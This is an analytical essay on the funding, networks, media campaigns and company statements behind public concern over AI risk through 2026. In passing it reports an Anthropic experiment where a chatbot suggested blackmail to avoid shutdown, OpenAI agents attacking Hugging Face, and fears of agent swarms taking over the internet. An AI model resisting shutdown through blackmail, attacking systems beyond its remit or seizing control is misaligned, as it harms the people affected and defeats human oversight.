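Most of the early money went to paying people to study the problem or to train others. Campos and Schiff list internships, conferences, online courses, support for independent researchers, and grants that kept Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes going. One programme, SERI MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for six months. The field had no degrees or established careers to judge applicants by, so funders often backed people without the usual credentials. Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate how much this mattered, and add that it let Open Philanthropy "express its strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

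The grant records are better evidence for the amplification account than anything from before 2015. In 2012 the whole field consisted of two small institutes, and a student convinced by Bostrom or Yudkowsky could do little about it except write a blog. By 2022 such a student could apply for a fellowship and then a job. The grants could have helped spread the ideas without directly changing anyone's mind, because they let people who were already convinced work on AI safety full-time, and people who do that recruit others.

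The money became much more visible in Washington after ChatGPT appeared. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) described several groups that had formed within months, most of them linked to EA. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy the year before to study AI governance. The Center for AI Safety, also an Open Philanthropy grantee, had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

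Two of the new groups had backers other than Open Philanthropy. Eric Gastfriend, who runs a telehealth company, said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation entirely by himself. Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute, which had already met two dozen lawmakers, started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. But Gastfriend had co-founded Harvard's EA student group, and Colson had helped run a project that aimed to start one at every college. So Open Philanthropy's grants don't account for all of EA's influence, some of which had no central funder.

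Politico reported the same month that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon's director replied that the fellowships did not serve particular policy goals and that he did not select people for their views on long-term risk. Open Philanthropy said that Horizon had devised the programme independently. That December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large and long-established think tank, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND confirmed that its staff had also helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

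A congressional office with nobody who understands AI will listen to a free expert, even if both replies are true. The fellowships got these experts heard but did less to produce lasting policy, since Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Some of Trump's own officials changed their minds in 2026 in reaction to Mythos, and they had little regard for the think tanks.

### Video creators and churches

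For most of this period donors gave the general public little attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how that changed in 2025 and 2026. ControlAI, a British non-profit, attracted just over 8,000 views in those two years for all the videos on its own channel, while one video that it paid an established YouTube creator to make with it reached 1.6 million. FLI has paid for 30 media projects since it launched an "accelerator" for them, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output during that time dealt with AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as extinction.

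Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said there was a "massive awareness gap" and that the public gets its information from creators. Hank Green's science channel took ControlAI's sponsorship for an episode that drew 1.8 million views. Green said he wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions, though he himself leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Coefficient declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not reply.

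Reaching people this way has little to do with merit as defined earlier. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Berkeley gathering about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views, though the experiment and the argument were unchanged.

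The pro-industry side pays creators too. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Wired investigation, describes a group called Build American AI. Marketing agencies working on its campaign offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The group is linked to a super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on elections. OpenAI and Palantir denied paying for it.

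FLI has also offered religious groups between $30,000 and $300,000 each for projects on "the challenges posed by the AGI race" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Dossier, a bitterly hostile newsletter, gives the fullest account in *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, but prints no reply from FLI or any of the churches. The account names recipients including a Buddhist initiative and a coalition of religious leaders in Nigeria. It also claims that a Mormon elder, Gerrit Gong, praised effective altruism as the height of morality, but quotes him saying only "We still need effective altruism", which in context may mean only generosity that works.

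Dossier infers that the clergy are lending their credibility for money. Some may be, and a grant tied to a theme does encourage people to preach on it. But for several of the religious statements it lists, such as a letter to Congress from 43 faith leaders, Dossier offers no evidence that the signatories were paid. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, stressed how unlikely the alliance is, telling the Inquirer that this was the only issue on which Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

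### Whether attention followed the grants

The 2015 grants came after AI safety had already drawn attention. Musk announced his gift five months after recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Oxford's announcement says that the growth of Bostrom's field followed the book. In GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy described the request for proposals as an important step for a "nascent field", so it was joining a field that already existed.

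From 2016 to 2022, by contrast, Open Philanthropy's grants grew while most politicians and voters had never heard the arguments. This period best fits the amplification account, because the grants paid for a large body of trained people before there was much demand for them. When journalists and ministers later wanted someone to explain the danger, grantees were ready to do it.

The order reversed again after ChatGPT's release. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy and other large funders rapidly increased their grants for policy work in response to the new public interest. The EA Forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* similarly predicts that more donors will arrive as AI safety becomes mainstream.

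Coefficient Giving gives similar reasons for its expansion in 2026. The head of its AI and biosecurity grants wrote that many experts now expected very powerful AI sooner. The official had also come to expect it sooner, citing rapid technical progress, programs that write software by themselves, the AI companies' revenue and personal experience of using the models. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and a $10 million award to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new research organisation called Resolution.

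News moved public opinion faster than grants did. Coefficient was on course to nearly triple its spending from 2025 to 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the pollster David Shor found that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reproduces his finding and notes that AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the grants pay for research and nobody expected them to shift polls. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that public alarm simply rises with donors' budgets.

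### The collapse of FTX

The collapse of FTX cut funding suddenly, so it tests the effect of sponsorship better than a gradual rise in grants does. Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022 and said it hoped to give away at least $100 million that year across all its causes. By August it had committed about $32 million to AI safety, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund closed, and many organisations that received money after 11 August had to return it.

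AI safety got more attention in 2023 than in any earlier year, even though its funding had been disrupted. This suggests that the attention did not depend on a steady supply of money. In March FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, several times what the Future Fund had given. In May Hinton left Google, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction.

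OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy. The reaction to ChatGPT would have hidden any fall in interest that the lost money might have caused, so it is hard to tell from the bankruptcy whether interest in AI safety depended on that money.

Organisations were also still relying on earlier grants. FLI could afford its letter because Buterin had endowed it the year before FTX's fund opened. The Center for AI Safety, which issued the best-known statement of 2023, had Open Philanthropy's support and had received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, before the exchange collapsed. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later went to court for details of that money.

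A third difficulty is that other sources replaced much of the money. SFF gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than half of everything it had given the cause since 2019 and nearly as much as the Future Fund's total. Tallinn may have been trying to fill the gap. In any case, the field lost only one of several donors, so the experiment can't show how it would have fared with none.

EA's own decline is more informative. The movement grew steadily until 2022, but FTX's collapse damaged it badly, and Robinson told AFP, in the interview Khaleej Times carried, that it was only now "on an up". EA and AI safety had shared donors and many of the same people, so if EA's recruiting had kept AI safety going, the two should have declined together. Instead, EA struggled for several years while AI safety reached heads of government. By 2023, then, the ideas could spread without growth in the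 movement that had paid for them. The comparison is limited because FTX's collapse hurt EA's reputation as well as its funding, and a politician could worry about AI without associating with EA.

The bankruptcy is therefore evidence against a simple version of the amplification account, in which attention follows the same year's grants. It is very weak evidence against a slower version, in which years of grants built the institutions and ChatGPT then gave them an audience. The slower version and the events account both predict what happened in 2023.

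### Next to the companies' budgets

Defenders often point out how small these sums are beside what companies spend on building AI. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI, more than 200 times the LessWrong post's figure for what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year. The same post estimated that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost a combined $32 million or so a year. In late 2025 Cari Tuna told Forbes India that "hundreds of billions of dollars" were going into making AI more capable. The bulletin's total for AI safety in 2025 was less than 0.3% of even $200 billion.

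The comparison is good evidence that donors can't outspend the industry, but it is less useful for explaining why the ideas spread. Companies spend nearly all their money on chips, data centres and engineers, while the donors pay people to study the danger and talk about it. In 2023, few people had the job of arguing the other side. For a question about persuasion, it is fairer to compare the donors' grants with what companies spend on lobbying and elections.

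The two budgets also partly overlap. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had just set up a joint fund with Tallinn and several foundations, worth over $10 million according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is the most awkward case. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute about it within the movement. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened the danger it was supposed to reduce. Moskovitz and others reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps a little sooner than planned, and that the grant may have given safety more weight there. There is no way to test what would have happened without the grant. But donors who wanted only to frighten people about AI are unlikely to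 have given so much to a company that was building it.

### Donors who own AI shares

Until recently, most of the field's money came from fortunes made outside AI, such as Moskovitz's from Facebook and Tallinn's from Skype. Whatever the donors' motives, AI companies' profits cannot explain how the ideas spread before about 2025, because the companies had hardly any profits and the donors didn't depend on them.

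Moskovitz's Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. He and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle earlier that year, and she told Forbes India that they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI. Because of the transfer, they will not get richer if Anthropic does well. They may still have more to give away, so a grant-maker that relies on them has some reason to hope for Anthropic's success.

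Much larger sums are on the way. Anthropic has gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company will also put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. That stock is worth another $75 billion at the same valuation. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and that its own safety research will continue inside the company, so the fund may do little for AI safety directly. About half its employees take part in a scheme that matches their gifts of shares. For some early recruits, the scheme added three dollars for every dollar they gave.

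Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. The $40 billion also covers every cause from malaria to wild animals. But if only 5% of it went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces the end of the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for years, and a new fund to build up the field before the money arrives.

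Stan worries most that outside scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on their share prices. Redwood Research, for example, is one of the two groups that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Coefficient's staff have recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years. A sharp fall in AI shares could shrink the funds that pay for such investigations, and an investigator's report could help cause that fall.

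The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer connection. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake Olson estimates is worth about $130 billion, and appoints the company's board. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team that makes its grants on AI risks. In one year the foundation has gone from giving nothing to being the third-largest funder in the bulletin's table, though its $250 million figure is extrapolated from grants announced so far.

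Anthropic's policy requires the outside bodies that review its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Karnofsky, who led the drafting of that policy, conceding that employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. A reviewer might therefore own no Anthropic shares but still depend on donations from people who do. Transformer has a similar problem because, as it discloses, its main funder is Coefficient.

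Some critics think the effect is already visible. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, says that Coefficient doesn't fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient turns down many applicants, including some it considers good, so a refusal alone is weak evidence for her claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, expressed a milder concern to The Philadelphia Inquirer. He doesn't think advocates raise the alarm to help the companies, but he sees "a real risk" that many are too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt them much.

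Tallinn's giving is evidence on the other side. He invested in Anthropic, yet the bulletin lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his funding priorities, all of which would hurt Anthropic if governments adopted them. But we can't predict from one donor how thousands of newly rich employees will behave, and many of them work at an AI company because they think it is doing more good than harm.

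Anthropic employees will have few places to put political money. In *The Flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that only a handful of groups in Washington are ready to receive it, and that they share one narrow strategy. His example is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Gastfriend once funded himself. It ran advertisements against a congresswoman whose draft bill would have strengthened federal oversight of the most advanced AI but overridden many state laws. Leicht liked the bill, so he is not a neutral judge of the campaign. But if he is right that so few groups are ready, the new money could decide which version of AI safety politicians hear, even if it convinces nobody that the danger is real. Many of the employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so there are no grant records yet of which groups they choose.

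## Network studies and claims of coordination

Grants also create ties between recipients, who end up in the same offices, training programmes and online forums. Critics on the left and right see these ties as a sign that a small group is promoting itself and its fears. Scholars who have studied the ties draw more limited conclusions.

### An "epistemic community"

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. The study is descriptive and examines four areas of the community's work. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the research in progress, lists them as career advice and web forums, AI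 forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

The article by Ahmed and her colleagues opens with an imaginary computer science student interested in the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on online forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that building the community and producing its research reinforce each other. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy groups, so the community keeps a voice in public debate.

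The study explains well how an interested student becomes a professional, but not why the arguments convinced her. It also leaves out comparable groups, such as AI ethics researchers, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other fields. It says FTX's money helped bring the ideas into the mainstream in 2022, but ChatGPT was released the same year.

### How rarely safety and ethics researchers write together

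Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety with AI ethics, which deals mainly with harms such as bias and discrimination in systems already in use. They started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. Fewer than one in ten of these matched keywords from both lists.

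They then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set. In their main result, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The figure would have been about half if authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, so the divide is real. But just over half of these authors had used keywords from both lists. The percentages for each camp and for the whole network are consistent only if the calculation has two categories, so Roytburg and Miller must have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a camp.

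They also counted how many pairs of authors were connected through a chain of co-authors, and found a smaller gap on this measure.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps | Connected within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to have a short connection to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. With randomly assigned labels, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would have been connected within five steps, so there is some separation between the camps. At seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs within a camp was no longer statistically significant.

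Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But when the labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration arises because a few prolific authors connect everyone else.

The bigger problem for our question is the study's broad definition of a safety researcher. Its safety keywords include "existential risk" but also "testing" and "robustness", and a paper on stopping chatbots from producing harmful text would qualify. Many of the researchers counted may never have worried about extinction. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where many committed believers publish. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and data, so someone could repeat the analysis with a narrower definition. The study shows that two groups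 of researchers seldom work together, but not that a closed network spread the fear of extinction.

### Agreement without outside checks

A close community can make an idea look better supported than it is. Suppose five researchers warn of danger, and each warning alone would justify multiplying the odds of danger by four. If all five reached their views independently, a listener should multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. If four of them simply trusted the first, their warnings add no evidence, and the listener should multiply by only four. Most real groups are somewhere in between, and an outsider can't easily tell where. People who find the arguments weak also tend to leave, so those who stay hear less and less disagreement.

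Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human values, publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, they need the "significant trust" of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences, and a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Alex Altair, who had been hiring for a research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger. These habits save time, but they also mean that fewer outsiders test the work.

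Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone. The study also did not code ordinary AI papers for comparison, so alignment may be no worse than the rest of the field. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations seriously.

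Transformer also cites a group of researchers who compare studies of "scheming" (AI systems secretly working against their makers) with ape-language research from half a century ago. They worry that people who expect to see rogue behaviour will read too much into ambiguous results, as the ape researchers did. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

The community became closed partly because universities didn't take its researchers seriously, so they had to find colleagues elsewhere. Until recently, Krueger says, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The subject is now popular, and applications to MATS, the mentoring programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years.

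AI companies are closed too, but their secrecy can keep alarming results from the public, whereas other filters discourage doubts about such results. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than for discussing its dangers. Another former employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

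### How many ties any small field would have

Friends, former colleagues and couples are common in any specialised line of work. Academics even have a name, the "two-body problem", for couples' difficulty in finding two university jobs in the same place.

If acquaintances were distributed at random in a field of 1,000 people who each knew 50 of the others, about 92% of pairs would have at least one acquaintance in common. Any two people would have only a 5% chance of knowing each other, but each of the other 998 would have a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 chance of knowing both of them. The chance that none of the 998 did would be 0.9975 to the power of 998, or about 8%.

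These numbers are invented, and real acquaintances cluster, which would lower the result. But people who run organisations probably know more than 50 others, and an investigator may also count shared donors, old jobs and past romances. Finding some connection between two people in such a field is therefore weak evidence that they are acting together. Roytburg and Miller checked their figures against random labels, but the writers who have mapped EA's influence offer no such comparison. A fair comparison would require searching just as hard for ties among climate scientists, or among the investors and officials who oppose AI regulation.

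Ties can also result from shared beliefs. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told AFP, in the explainer The Standard carried, that EA is an easier sell to people who base their decisions on data. If so, EA would attract engineers and entrepreneurs, who would then meet, share houses and fund each other. A map of their ties drawn years later would look much the same whether the friendships had spread the beliefs or resulted from them.

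Members of the field also map it. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes an attempt in spring 2026 to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. The work relied almost entirely on public information, so the field's structure is hardly secret, though the field can still be very influential.

### The case that September was staged

Soon after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, users of X began tracing the finances of people who were calling for a slowdown. The conservative blogger DataRepublican writes that the same label "kept popping up", and then announced a map of the effective altruism (EA) network. This method starts with people who called for a slowdown and looks for what they have in common. It leaves out effective altruists who stayed quiet, and people such as Steve Bannon who want tighter control of AI and have no evident tie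 to EA. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes a left-wing version of the argument, that the movement's money increasingly goes to effective altruists.

The Stanford Review has the most specific evidence that somebody planned the events of September. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted the thread within 15 minutes. One belonged to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, and another to Daniel Kokotajlo. Over the next two days Coxon appeared on Fox News, CBS and MSNBC, among other outlets. The Review lists 27 members of Congress who shared his post.

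*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter in July, acknowledged "organizational support" from two non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards. Encode's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

This is good evidence of planning. A newspaper can't interview a source, check his story and publish it before he has spoken publicly unless he approached the paper or agreed to talk. Calvin and Kokotajlo could have learned of the resignation from the Journal's article, but they were unlikely to find an account with no followers by chance, so someone probably sent them the link. It's reasonable to conclude that Coxon prepared the announcement and that some advocates knew it was coming.

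It is much harder to conclude that Jacob Coxon did not mean what he said. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and he said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He therefore kept a financial interest in AI, though his thread accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, which would be an odd thing to admit if someone had scripted the resignation to cause as much alarm as possible.

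Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic supported parts of Coxon's account. Fortune (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Hubinger and Marks were Coxon's colleagues, so their statements are not independent evidence of the danger, though they are better evidence of what people at the company believe.

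DataRepublican thinks effective altruists campaign so hard because EA's reasoning allows even a tiny chance of extinction to outweigh every other concern, so they need only show that the risk is above zero. Hubinger's estimate is far from tiny, and someone who accepted it would not need EA's philosophy to be worried. DataRepublican's explanation also assumes that effective altruists sincerely fear extinction, whereas the Review suggests that AI safety may be a cover for the network's "ultimate motives", which it doesn't identify.

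Planning does not explain the size of the response either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had given much the same warning before. Some of the same advocates had publicised those warnings. If they could make a post go viral whenever they wanted, it's hard to see why they waited until 2026. One important difference in 2026 was that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier. The Journal's interview, the novelty of the resignation and luck may also have helped.

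### Checking the names

The Stanford Review's argument depends heavily on who its subjects are and whom they know. Several of its descriptions are wrong or misleading.

The article says that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The fund mainly distributes his money, but he was one of five founders of the institute, which Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre have run. The article also calls Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a "fellow effective altruist", which is misleading. Crawford is a leading figure in the progress movement, which wants faster technological and economic growth. That movement overlaps with effective altruism, but in 2021 he wrote an essay on how its outlook differs from that of longtermist effective altruists.

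Crawford appears in the article because Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's leaders, once worked at his institute. The Review leaves out Adler's more relevant job, working on safety at OpenAI for several years. Page Hedley, Guidelight's other leader, had been a policy adviser there. Their experience at OpenAI is a simpler explanation for why they would help AI employees organise a letter.

The article also links Hedley to Sam Bankman-Fried, because Hedley worked at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed in 2022, and by the Review's own dates Hedley was at Longview from 2024 to 2025.

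Some of the ties are real and relevant. METR, one of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is married to Christiano, who is a former housemate of Dario Amodei. But Transformer notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and such ties could as easily make them too gentle with those companies as too alarmist. The basic facts of the attack don't depend on METR, since OpenAI and Hugging Face had both disclosed it.

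The Review treats accounts on the EA Forum as signs of membership, although anyone can open one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Redwood Research's co-founder, Buck Shlegeris, have had accounts since 2014, and Hedley since 2015. If the accounts do indicate membership, these people were involved with EA more than a decade before the Hugging Face attack, at a time when there were few jobs in AI safety. This counts against the idea that they adopted their concerns for the campaign.

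The article includes no replies from the people it names. EA's representatives have answered such charges only in general terms. In the AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said it was a good thing EA had no leader, even if it meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader makes central direction less likely but doesn't rule out a few friends planning something together.

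### Organised publicity and manufactured belief

Campaigners for almost every political cause plan their publicity. They choose when to release a letter, offer a newspaper an exclusive and ask their friends to share the letter. None of this requires anyone to say something they don't believe. A belief is manufactured only if people profess a fear they don't have, or acquire one from a campaign that would have persuaded them regardless of the facts.

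The evidence about the September events fits organised publicity well. Guidelight and Encode helped the employees organise, but about 1,300 people still chose to sign. Some may have signed because their colleagues did. The letter asked the government to slow the work of the signatories' own employers, many of which pay staff partly in shares. The Review does not claim that anyone paid the signatories, and it cites no message or witness showing that they doubted what they signed.

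Friendship within EA also doesn't easily explain the endorsements of Amodei's essay. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both endorsed it, though they run competing companies and have been in open conflict for years. They may have had commercial reasons for endorsing it, but that is a separate charge from the Review's charge about EA's social network.

A better example of hidden sponsorship is Irreplaceable, a campaign that wants AI development paused and placed under public control. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that it launched on 28 August, eleven days before Coxon's thread, and was offering organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen colleges each ahead of student walkouts planned for October. The campaign does not name its donors, and one of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. But its staff include veterans of climate groups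 such as the Sunrise Movement, who would know how to organise a protest without help from effective altruists.

Students may join a walkout because they are already worried about AI, and many people who attend a protest have never met its paid staff. But when organisers are paid to produce a turnout, its size is a poor measure of how many students would have acted on their own. Secrecy about the donors makes it even harder to judge whose campaign it is.

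The Review's charge that the network manipulated the public would be stronger with records from before 8 September. Messages between Coxon, the Journal and the advocates could show who first suggested the interview and whether anyone offered him money or a job. Drafts of Amodei's essay could show whether he was already planning to publish it when he learned of the resignation. The Review has produced neither, so its case rests on the timing and on the ties between the people involved.

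## Conduct of AI companies and investors: statements, lobbying and election spending

Amodei and the other heads of AI companies have far more money at stake than the advocates who shared Coxon's thread. They have also left a better record of what they want, because a company that lobbies on a bill or pays for an election campaign has to take a side.

### Three ways that fear could pay

Critics often say, without explaining how, that AI companies profit from fear of AI. A company could do so in at least three ways, each of which would lead it to behave differently.

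A company might want rules that its rivals cannot afford. If complying with a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. A company with this motive would ask for licences and audits, and would want them to cover small companies and open models, which anyone can download and alter.

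Warnings might also work as advertising. A product that could end the world must be powerful, so warning about it could attract investors, customers and recruits. A company that wanted this hype would not need any law to pass. It would warn most loudly when it needed money, and it would welcome similar warnings from its employees.

Or the fear might distract politicians from present harms, as Kayser-Bril argues. A company that wanted this distraction would offer voluntary promises in place of binding rules.

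### What technology chiefs have said

In December 2024 Garrison Lovely collected technology leaders' statements about extinction to test the idea that fear of AI serves their industry. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms. His article in Obsolete, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, reports that Musk was the only current head of one of these firms who had said outright that AI threatens humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has perhaps gained more from AI than any other company, said AI was no different from a microwave oven.

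According to Metz's *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, and brought along Yann LeCun and other Facebook researchers. Zuckerberg didn't want politicians to think that companies like his would harm the world by rushing into AI.

Sam Altman's public statements about AI became more optimistic as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, ten months before the company's launch, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he said AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". By November 2023 he no longer thought everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction and named only one drawback, disruption to jobs. Amodei also changed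 his emphasis. In October 2024 he published a long essay about AI's benefits, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributes these changes to pressure from investors and lawyers, and above all to fear of regulation.

The survey is good evidence that the technology industry as a whole does not use the risk of extinction to sell its products. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because the head of Apple or Amazon has many other products to sell. Altman's change of tone is ambiguous too, because a founder who used fear to attract recruits and donors would also have dropped it once he had plenty of both and regulators were paying attention. But he wrote his starkest warning before he had an AI company to promote.

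A company's size no longer predicts whether its chief executive will sound alarmed, as Lovely found it once did. Anthropic was far larger in September 2026 than in 2024, yet Amodei (2026) was much gloomier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Huang and Zuckerberg, meanwhile, were still urging Trump to regulate lightly.

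The attack may explain Amodei's change, but so may money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but the warning did not frighten investors away.

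Warnings have also cost the companies money. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Warnings that lead to such restrictions are poor advertising, though a company might not foresee the restrictions when it issues the warnings.

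Zvi Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt the hype explanation. When Palisade Research, a safety group, published interviews about extinction, most of the interviewees were former employees of AI companies. Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that current staff, especially at Anthropic, face cultural pressure not to speak and sometimes lack permission. He argued that if the companies wanted to push the story, they would not silence the people best placed to tell it. This is fair evidence against hype as the main motive, but it is not conclusive. Most companies control what their staff say in public, and one that profited from a measured warning by its chief executive might still fear an unscripted one from an engineer.

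### Sacks's case that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals

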